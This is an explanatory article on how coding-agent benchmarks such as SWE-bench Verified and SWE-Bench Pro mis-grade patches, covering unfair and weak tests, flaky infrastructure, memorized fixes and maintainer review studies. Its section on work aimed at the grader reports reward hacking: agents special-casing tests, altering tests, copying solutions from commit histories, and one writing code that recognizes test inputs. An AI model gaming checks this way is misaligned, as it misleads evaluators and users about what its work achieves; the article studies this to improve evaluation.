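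Repairs to SWE-Bench Pro also suggest that tests rejected correct patches. The instructions for one task were to list the applications installed on a Mac and keep their names exactly as the system returned them. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`, and no agent in the original setup solved the task. Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending and left the test unchanged. All five systems they tried then passed. Of the 27 tasks they report repairing in this way, 18 had been failed by every original setup, and all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 after the repair. Some of these systems are newer than the original ones, which may have helped, but a better model could not have guessed a rule that contradicted its instructions.

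At least one system solves each of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. The team discarded the other 89 of the original 731 tasks, mostly for faults in the tests or the grading setup, so this result doesn't show that all the original tasks could be solved.

Some never-solved tasks do seem to show a real limit. In the comparison described above, 30 of the failed patches belonged to tasks that no top submission had resolved and neither judge had flagged. None of the 30 passed after the model loosened those tests, whereas 73% of the regraded patches passed on the flagged tasks that no submission had resolved.

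Even a solved task may have unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had marked as almost impossible. One requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

A public label for each task, showing whether its tests are fair and why, would settle part of this dispute. Anyone could then check which of the 12 small tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied have fair tests. Failures on those tasks would need another explanation, such as the two researchers' proposal that the agents made changes at the wrong level. OpenAI's audit gives only rates and a few examples. Aggarwal and Hu have released their data, but a language model produced the labels.

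Even a reliable label would not show whether the agent's patch is correct, because an agent can write a bad patch for a task that has an unfair test. In the Matplotlib task described earlier, where a figure's resolution doubled each time a user saved and loaded it, an evaluator can test the patch directly by applying it, saving and loading a figure, and checking whether its resolution has changed.

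### Unstable tests and machines

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran the reference patches of 120 SWE-Bench Pro tasks three times each to find out how often grading is unreliable. The reference patch failed every time on two tasks. On a third, it passed only when the grader had the packages it normally downloads from the internet. Four more tasks, all from one JavaScript project, ran out of memory.

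The team also reran 112 patches that the official grader had rejected, and nine of them (8%) passed in every run. Ding and colleagues did not look for the cause, so an unreliable machine or some other difference between the two setups could explain the original rejections. Either way, 8% is a high proportion of rejections to depend on where the tests run.

Grading was more consistent on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers took 1,929 archived results and graded each patch six times. Only two patches got mixed verdicts, both on the same Sphinx task. Another 23 got the same verdict all six times, but it differed from the archived one. Nine of those were on Sphinx tasks whose tests fetch a web page that the sealed containers could not reach.

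A setup can also work for the reference patch and fail for other correct patches. To keep agents and graders off the internet, some evaluators store the packages that the reference patch needs in advance. Ding and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks, chosen because their reference patches change a package version. The reference patch passed on all 11, but six of 15 patches written by agents, all of which had passed before, failed because they used a package version that was not in the store. All six passed once the researchers added the missing packages.

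Resource limits have a larger effect while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The experiment ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six computing resource settings. The strictest shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for the task, and the loosest set no limit.

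| Resources available | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strictest setup |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within chance variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Tripling the recommended resources prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a solution. Above three times the recommended amount, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could now install large packages and run heavy test suites, which let them solve tasks they couldn't have solved before. So only part of the 6-point gain comes from correcting unfair failures, and the rest comes from making the test easier. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

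By contrast, when Ding and colleagues cut the processing power for grading finished patches from four processors to a quarter of one, verdicts changed only for the two patches with mixed verdicts. Evaluators should therefore worry most about the limits that apply during the agent's run. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Repeating a run can shift a score by that much too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

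Repairing faulty tasks can change scores even more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in the instructions, tests or environments of 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, while the ranking of 19 agents stayed nearly the same. The ranking was less stable in Aggarwal and Hu's study, where 28 of the top 30 submissions would change places if every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as resolved. Those submissions started within 43 tasks of one another, so small gains were enough to reorder them.

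### Checking one rejected patch

An evaluator who suspects that the tests rejected a correct patch can check in four steps. For example, a patch for `pylint-4551` might make the diagrams show type hints but have no function called `get_annotation`.

1. Read the failure message. Here it is an import error that names `get_annotation`, which suggests a narrow test. A failed comparison between two values may mean a wrong patch or a test that accepts only one of several good answers. A timeout, a failed download or a lack of memory suggests the environment.
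2. Search the task text for the name or behavior that the test requires. If it isn't there, search the original code as well, because a developer could reasonably infer a detail from the way the project already does things. OpenAI gave its reviewing agents access to each repository for this reason. `get_annotation` is not in the issue, and the pull request created it, so the agent had no way to know the name.
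3. Try an alternative correct patch. The quickest way is to change only the disputed detail, in this case by adding a function called `get_annotation` that calls the agent's own code. If all the tests then pass, the name was the only obstacle. If another test fails, the evaluator returns to the first step with the new message, since the import error had kept the other tests from running. A slower but stronger check is to have someone who has seen neither the tests nor the reference patch write a solution from the task text. Dan and colleagues kept an edit to a task's instructions only if such a solution passed.
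4. Rerun the reference patch several times on the same machine, along with the original code. The reference patch should always pass and the original code should always fail. Three runs will catch a test that is always broken but can easily miss a flaky one. If a test fails at random in 10% of runs, the chance of three clean runs is 0.9³, or 73%. It takes 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

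If the evaluator loosens the test instead of changing the patch, the new test must still fail on the original code. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, gives an example of such a repair. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 made a program accept a new text format, as the task required, and kept its support for an older one. All three failed a check that involved the older format. The same patches passed the repaired tests.

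The kind of repair determines how much work evaluators must repeat. If only the tests changed, they just need to regrade the saved results. After a change to the task text, the tools or the memory limit, they must rerun the agents, because different instructions or resources might have led an agent to write a different patch. Terminal-Bench's version numbers distinguish between these two kinds of change.

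## Checking whether a pass was earned

Accepted patches need checking too, because an agent can pass every hidden test without solving the task. The tests may check too little to catch a wrong patch. The model may have memorized the published fix during training. Or the agent may try to satisfy the grader instead of solving the task, for example by looking up the solution. A memorized or copied patch can be correct but is poor evidence that the agent could fix a new bug.

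| Reason for the pass | Is the patch wrong? | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tests check too little | Yes | How the changed code behaves on other inputs |
| The model remembers the fix | Often not | Details in the patch that the agent had no way to know |
| The agent works towards the grader | Sometimes | The trajectory |

### Writing tests that catch wrong patches

The plotting library seaborn has a function, `PolyFit`, that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The task `seaborn-3010` is to make it handle missing data. An agent called IBM SWE-1.0 wrote a patch that drops the missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the two lists then differ in length. In the hidden test, x and y are missing from the same rows, so the lists stay equally long and the patch passes. If a row is missing only its x value, the patch raises an error.

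Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, exposed this fault with an additional test. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository, and picks the places where new tests belong.
2. The model writes tests for those places. It makes 61 attempts per task, most of them with settings that encourage variety.
3. A program runs the new tests on the reference patch and on every agent's patch that passed the original tests. If the results differ, the program marks the agent's patch as suspicious.
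4. Two of the researchers read the suspicious patches and the new tests, and decide whether the original tests were too weak.

The new tests revealed gaps in 23 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 599 passing patches for those Lite tasks, and the new tests rejected 170 of them (28%). On Verified, the new tests rejected 92 of 584 passing patches (16%).

The researchers also found a fault in the grading script. Its parser, which reads test names and results from the log, is built to read one test per line, but some Django tests take up two, with the name on the first and a description and result on the second. For one such test, the parser recorded the name as "Regression for #9362". Errors of this kind affected the lists of required tests in more than half of the tasks. With a repaired parser and corrected lists, 64 previously accepted patches on Lite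 and 79 on Verified failed.

Together, the new tests and the repaired parser exposed 176 wrongly accepted patches on Lite and 169 on Verified, counting patches that failed both checks only once. The corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on Lite and 11 of the 45 on Verified. Amazon Q Developer Agent had led the Verified leaderboard with 55.0% to devlo's 54.2%, but it lost seven patches and devlo lost three, leaving them tied at 53.6%.

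### Comparing accepted patches with the reference

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, including those that the official grader skips. After they excluded flaky tests and tests of code formatting, 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passes. Counting these patches as failures lowered the agents' resolve rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

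They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests on which the agent's patch and the reference patch give different results. It runs each test 20 times on both patches to screen out flaky tests. PatchDiff found different behavior in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 whose differences had not shown up when the researchers ran all the project's tests.

A patch can behave differently and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issues did not specify which behavior was right.

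One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, which sometimes raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point. The agent's patch switched off the check in those situations. The false error disappeared, but SymPy then also accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 wrong patches also fixed the reported problem but broke something else.

An undecided case came from Matplotlib, where saving a certain figure with pickle caused a crash. The agent's patch leaves out the figure's canvas, the object that Matplotlib draws on, so it is missing when the user reloads the figure. The reference patch keeps the canvas available, but the issue only requires that the crash stop.

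The undecided cases make a large difference to the overall estimate:

- If only the clearly wrong patches count, 22/77 of the 260 is about 74. The full test run caught another 23 wrong patches that PatchDiff had missed, for a total of 97, or 11% of all accepted patches.
- If the undecided patches are all wrong too, 73/77 of the 260 is about 246. With the same 23, the total is 269, or 31%.

Wang and colleagues use the first method and estimate that wrong patches raise the average resolve rate by 6.4 points (6.2 in the paper's summary). Both methods assume that the 77 patches are typical of the 260, and neither counts wrong patches that both checks missed.

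### Stronger tests for newer agents

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied a more aggressive method to 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. GPT-5 first writes tests for code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests to reject them. The second stage matters because a test can run a line of code without checking whether its result is right.

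The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), spread over 251 of the 500 tasks. The average resolve rate fell by 14.6 points. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches.

A larger number of rejections does not by itself prove that the new tests are better. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that requiring a fixed set of patches to pass more tests can only reduce the number of passes or leave it unchanged. An unfair new test would lower the score in the same way as a good one. The *SWE-ABS* team read the new tests for all 500 tasks, found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch, and corrected those tests before reporting its main result. Without any of the new tests for those 53 tasks, there are still 1,683 rejections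 (15.2%).

One of the paper's examples is debatable. The task was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program, which requires text. The new test rejects 25 previously accepted patches because they do not convert a password stored as a number into text. The reference patch does convert it, but the original tests use only text passwords, and the paper's summary of the request does not mention numbers. A reviewer could conclude either that the patches missed a special case or that the new test is too broad. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. The largest groups were logic errors (47) and incomplete fixes (35). They report no correct patches among the 100, but they did not set out to measure how often the new tests were unfair.

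| Check on SWE-bench Verified | Accepted patches | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, new tests, 26 weakly tested tasks only | 584 | 92 (15.8%) |
| Wang and colleagues, all project tests | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| Wang and colleagues, different behavior | 877 | 260 (29.6%) |
| *SWE-ABS*, new tests | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

By a cautious estimate, about one in ten accepted patches is wrong. The estimate is cautious because it excludes patches whose correctness cannot be determined from the issue. It is based on agents from 2024 and 2025, so it may not apply to models that now score above 95%.

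Harder benchmarks have weak tests too. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the *SWE-ABS* tests lowered the average resolve rate by 16.5 points. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop on the full benchmark would probably be smaller.

OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark gives much lower figures. The 4.1% and 9.4% reported earlier for low-coverage tests amount to about 30 and 69 of the 731 public tasks. But the filter that selected tasks for review relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it could easily miss tasks with weak tests, which tend to produce passes. The two reviews also counted a task as low-coverage only if that was its main fault.

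### Passing from memory

Most benchmark tasks come from public projects, and AI companies train models on public code. This can lead to contamination, where a model has already seen the reference patch, the discussion around it or a later version of the project.

OpenAI tested whether models had memorized tasks in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each one. GPT-5 had the task description, the reference patch and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much prior knowledge of the task each answer showed. Where the evidence was strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts. All three models could reproduce details of some fixes or task descriptions.

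The published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the benchmark's name and a task number, `django-11099`. It returned the problem and the fix, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames. It could not have worked this out from the prompt.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from the description of `django-11451` and wrote the condition that the reference patch adds. It called its patch approximate.
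- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the task `astropy-13236`. The reference patch deletes those lines, so they were already in the old code that every agent receives. The quotation shows that the model knew the project, but it is weaker evidence that it remembered the solution.

OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores. The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference patch word for word.

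Another approach is to compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar material. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% elsewhere. The second figure suggests that models can often guess a path without having seen the task. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which uses more recent issues, the best agent resolved 23.0% of tasks from the projects in SWE-bench and 18.9% of tasks from other projects, although the other projects were generally simpler. Familiarity with the projects is one explanation, but the tasks also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to memory alone.

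*Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions and treating identical answers as a sign of memorization, since reasoned answers should vary. This test is likely to work poorly on simple bugs. Kim and colleagues found that successful models nearly always change the same functions, so an obvious fix may look the same every time even if the model hasn't memorized it.

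Sometimes the issue already contains the solution. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) checked the 112 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4 that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, a resolve rate of 22.4%. By the study's percentages, 14 were incorrect, 11 were incomplete and about 37 had a solution in the issue text or comments. Removing all three groups leaves 50 patches and lowers the resolve rate to 10.0%. The passes in the last group are weak evidence that an agent can work out a solution itself, though excluding them is a harsh standard for everyday work, where users often suggest fixes and developers are free to use them.

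### Why memory helps most when the tests are unfair

The `edit_only` task described earlier, `django-14725`, shows how contamination and unfair tests interact. An agent could solve the stated problem and still fail if its parameter name differed from the one the tests expected. GPT-5.2 used the expected name, which came from Django's release notes, and passed without needing to reproduce the patch from memory.

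On a task with fair tests, a capable agent can pass whether or not it remembers the maintainers' code. When the tests require a name that the task doesn't state, the agent has to guess, so remembering even a little of that code can turn an almost certain failure into a pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, makes the same argument about that benchmark. It reports an audit of the whole set, judges 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written, and concludes that some tests reward models for guessing what the maintainers had in mind or for having memorized their code.

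The two faults partly cancel in the overall score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which have unfair tests that require an unstated name. Agent A writes correct patches for 70% of the tasks in each group and remembers the required name in half of the unfair ones. Agent B writes correct patches for 75% of each group and remembers none of the names.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches on the 80 fair tasks | 56 | 60 |
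| Correct patches on the 20 unfair tasks | 14 | 15 |
| Unfair tasks passed | 7 | 0 |
| Score | 63% | 60% |
| True share of correct patches | 70% | 75% |

Memory raises Agent A's score from 56% to 63%, which is closer to the true 70% but puts it ahead of the better agent. An evaluator who corrects only one of the faults can make the score less accurate. Removing Agent A's seven remembered passes while keeping the unfair tests lowers its score back to 56%, even though all seven patches were correct.

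### Work aimed at the grader

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates passes due to weak tests from passes that an agent gets through a shortcut. It calls the second kind reward hacking, a term for raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. There are three general kinds:

- Special-casing tests. The code handles the inputs in the tests but does not do the general job.
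- Changing tests. The agent alters the tests or the grading program so that its code passes.
- Looking up the solution. The agent finds the original pull request or a later version of the code.

The standard SWE-bench procedure limits the second kind because it grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project, using the benchmark's own tests. Stronger tests can't detect the third kind, because it can produce a flawless patch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories. Evaluators can prevent much of this copying by removing later commit history and network access, as Epoch AI does.

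Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to measure reward hacking on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can see and run tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as:

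gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 65% of the hidden ones has a gap of 33 points. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap was about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the system chose which version of the program to improve next. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those where it was over 25,000. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

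These figures are too high to use as rates of deliberate cheating. Zhao and colleagues argue that the specification requires the combinations, so any gap shows that the agent gamed the visible tests. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database and gets the interaction between two features wrong also produces a gap. Claude Fable 5.1's page-layout program, described earlier, passed all its public tests and failed hidden ones because it misunderstood part of the specification. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill.

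The study contains one clear case of special-casing. An agent that had to build a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, instead wrote 2,900 lines that recognized the test inputs. Someone has to read the code to find cases like this, because an ordinary bug can produce the same gap.

An experiment that Wu and colleagues describe shows how passing visible tests and solving the task can drift apart without any attempt to cheat. On 449 tasks, a system revised its patches using the results of model-written tests, and the researchers then ran the hidden tests:

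| Model | Stage | Passed the model-written tests | Of these, failed the hidden evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

For each model, 22 more patches passed the visible tests after revision. The number that also passed the hidden evaluation rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o, so revision helped, but the visible results exaggerated the improvement.

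### Lucky passes

A trajectory can also reveal passes where the agent took no shortcut but worked poorly. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call a pass lucky if the agent, for example, made repeated blind attempts or didn't check its patch. They studied 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

Their program labels each action as exploring, editing, checking or organizing the work. It combines other successful runs on the same task into a map of approaches that worked, then scores each run out of 100 for how well it matches the map and how orderly it is. Passing runs that score below 47 count as lucky. There were 122 lucky runs (10.7%), and the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

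| Kind of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one works | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests do not catch | 41 |
| Short run with no checking | 19 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused search | 5 |

Only the second row directly suggests a wrong patch. Those 41 runs are 3.6% of all passes, well below the estimates of wrong patches above. But the program identifies them from the trajectory, and nobody ran stronger tests on their patches. The label "lucky" hardly fits the 15 unusual but valid runs, because the agents solved the task differently from the others.

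The cutoff of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers chose it because it separated passing from failing runs well in a pilot study, but then applied it to a score calculated differently. Ten of the 47 tasks account for 63% of the lucky passes, so a model's lucky-pass rate depends partly on which tasks it solves. A low process score is a good reason to inspect a patch, but it should not turn a pass into a failure on its own.

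### Checking one accepted patch

An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular pass was earned can combine these methods:

1. Run all the project's tests on the agent's patch and on the reference patch. A test that only the agent's patch fails, every time, points to damage outside the area that the grader checked.
2. Change the inputs in the hidden tests one at a time. For `seaborn-3010`, this means removing a value from x but not from y. If the two patches behave differently, the issue text should decide which is right. If it doesn't, the honest verdict is "unclear".
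3. List any names or exact values that the tests require and that appear in the patch but not in the issue or the old code. `edit_only` would be on this list. One match may be a coincidence, but several suggest that the agent remembered the fix or looked it up.
4. Read the trajectory for access to the published solution or the grading files. If the agent used either, the run is not evidence of its ability, even if the patch is good enough to keep.

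These steps can't rule out that the model remembered the fix. A remembered fix for an ordinary bug may contain no unusual names, come from a tidy trajectory and pass every extra test. To find out whether a model can solve such problems without relying on memory, an evaluator needs tasks written or published after the model's training data ends.

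## Comparing test results with what maintainers accept

A project's maintainers can reject a patch that fixes the bug and passes fair tests. They have to look after the code once the contributor has moved on, so besides checking whether the patch works, they consider whether it harms other parts of the software, whether the next developer will understand it, and whether it fits the way the project already does things.

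*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library that checks and converts data. A contributor wanted to let users leave out certain extra fields when saving data. The first version did that, but it also changed a public format that other programs rely on. A reviewer objected that this could break those programs and suggested adding a parameter instead, and the contributor agreed. Both versions would pass a test that only checks whether the right fields are left out.

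### METR's maintainer study

In a March 2026 study, METR measured how far the two standards differ. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by agents and 47 of the human-written reference patches. Of the agents' patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to check for wrongly rejected patches, as described earlier.

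The agents' patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to one they would merge.

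Some of the conditions favored the agents. METR removed debugging files that the agents had left behind, asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, and told them that the patches had passed an automated grader.

As mentioned earlier, the maintainers accepted only about 68% of the reference patches. The projects had merged all of these in the past, so some rejections reflect taste or changed standards more than a fault in the patch. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

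adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores stay the same, because all the reference patches pass the tests.

METR's figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57% of the tasks on average and that the maintainers accepted a patch on about 22.5%, a gap of 35 percentage points. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to 33% and narrows the gap to 24 points, which is METR's main result. The same figures imply that the maintainers accepted about four in ten of the agents' test-passing patches and nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

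The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 reference patches. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be roughly 15 points at 54% and 29 points at 80%, so the gap is real but its size is less certain than those margins suggest. The maintainers may also have recognized some patches that their projects had already merged. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

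METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch passes if the maintainer considers it more than 80% of the way to one they would merge. About 85% of the reference patches met this standard. After the same kind of adjustment, the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores, so small final corrections do not explain the difference.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches and another all the Sphinx patches, so the difference between those two projects could reflect the strictness of the project, the reviewer or both.

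### Why the maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers could choose among three main reasons:

- Core functionality: the patch does not properly solve the issue or has bugs.
- Breaks other code: the patch damages something elsewhere in the project.
- Code quality: the patch is too long, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without solving the issue. Claude Opus 4 improved little on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in acceptance, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more had poor quality as their only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

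The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasizes that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, not only for style. Those patches are false passes, which stronger tests are meant to catch. METR's gap therefore includes both wrong patches and working patches that the project would not want, so it can't be added to the earlier estimate that about one in ten accepted patches is wrong.

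### Is the gap growing?

Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance. METR calls this weak evidence. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the leading ones at the time of their release. On the scikit-learn tasks, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

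Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses the same acceptance rates to argue that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The author fitted several lines to the five models' rates, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its rate from the others. A flat line had a smaller average squared error (0.0100) than METR's rising one (0.0129). But with five noisy points, a flat line can easily predict best even if there is a real upward trend, because it doesn't require estimating a slope. These data therefore can't establish whether acceptance improved.

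METR also used each standard to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the tests give a much longer horizon, but the exact values are uncertain. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are of similar length, so the calculation has to extrapolate.

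### What METR does not claim

METR objects to reading a benchmark score of 60% as the share of real issues that a model can resolve, but it does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. It also does not present the study as a fair contest between agents and people, since the agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, while human developers normally can. Because of these limits, METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompts could solve many of the problems with quality and project standards.

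The reviews also differed from normal ones because the patches applied to old versions of the projects, where the automated checks that usually run on a pull request no longer worked. The maintainers therefore could not see test or style results. The study covers one scaffold and part of one benchmark.

METR's study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later results suggest that the problem persisted in newer models. *Introducing FrontierCode* by Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) grades patches by criteria that maintainers wrote, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores can't be compared with METR's because the tasks are different.

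An acceptance rate also doesn't show how much work a rejected patch still needs, which could be anything from renaming one variable to a complete rewrite. METR suggests measuring how long agents and people each take to produce a finished patch. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, and it thinks the gap between passing tests and passing review may partly explain why. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which more recent models speed developers up.

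### Turning review comments into tests

Maintainers' time is expensive, and two of them may disagree about the same patch. *SWE-Gate*, a benchmark from September 2026, tries to make part of their judgment repeatable by writing tests for the kinds of changes that reviewers request. Its developers built each task in four steps:

1. A language model collects explicit requests from review comments on merged pull requests. A filter removes vague requests and those about formatting, naming, documentation or tests alone.
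2. An agent looks for a place in a related project where the same requirement would make sense, and plants a bug there.
3. The agent writes a functional test for the bug and a constraint test for the requirement. It also writes two sample repairs, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both.
4. A program confirms these results by running the tests. A language model and then a person check that the task is realistic.

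In one task, a function that exports tables silently accepts a number type that the file format does not support. The repair must make the function raise an error, and the functional test checks that it does. The added requirement is that the error message names the unsupported type, so the constraint test looks for `complex128` in it.

The benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 Python projects. Four models attempted each task twice, once with the added requirement in the instructions and once without it:

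| Model | Passed the functional tests, requirement given | Of these, failed the constraint tests | Same failure rate, requirement not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (29.5%) | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (35.8%) | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (35.6%) | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 79.2% |
| All four | 644 | 221 (34.3%) | about 49% |

The 34.3% is the fairer figure, because a test for a requirement the agent never received is a wide test in the sense used earlier. But about a third of the working patches failed even though the agents had been given the requirement. Stating the requirement also lowered GPT-5.4-mini's functional success from 71.6% to 61.7%, perhaps because the extra demand led it away from a simpler repair, although each model had only one run per task in each condition.

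Requirements to generalize a fix beyond the reported case were some of the hardest for the three stronger models to meet. GPT-5.5 met 63% of these requirements after fixing the bug, compared with 82% of the requirements to distinguish a missing value from an empty one.

*SWE-Gate* can't show how often a maintainer would reject a patch. The requirements come from real reviews, but the agent moved them into other projects whose maintainers never asked for them. Each task tests only the requirement it was built around, and the filter removed requests about naming and formatting, which a reviewer might well make. A patch can pass both sets of tests and still be hard to read.

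### Merge rates in real projects

Agents also open pull requests in working projects, where maintainers decide whether to merge them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 such pull requests from five agents, 71.5% of which were merged. The rate was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. An agent that mostly edits documentation will therefore look better by merge rate than one that mostly fixes bugs.

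The choice of projects matters at least as much. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests to files that set up servers, networks and other computing resources. Some came from developers' ordinary accounts but contained traces of an agent. Projects merged 87.4% of these, compared with 78.9% of human pull requests. But within the same project, maintainers were 4 percentage points less likely to merge the agent-assisted pull requests than the human ones.

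This reversal can happen when agents do more of their work in lenient projects. Suppose project A merges 90% of human pull requests and 86% of agents' pull requests, and project B merges 60% and 56%, respectively. If people split their pull requests evenly between the two projects, their overall merge rate is 75%. If agents send 90% of theirs to project A, their overall rate is 83%, even though their rate is lower in each project.

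Barrak and colleagues found a larger deficit, 8.4 points, for the same type of change in the same project when the agent's role was openly declared. This could be because the patches were worse, reviewers were harder on agents, or developers took less care over work they had fully delegated.

People sometimes merge code that no one else has approved. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests in the same projects. A third party approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Projects then merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones. The rest of the gap in merge rates came from people who merged their own work without approval.

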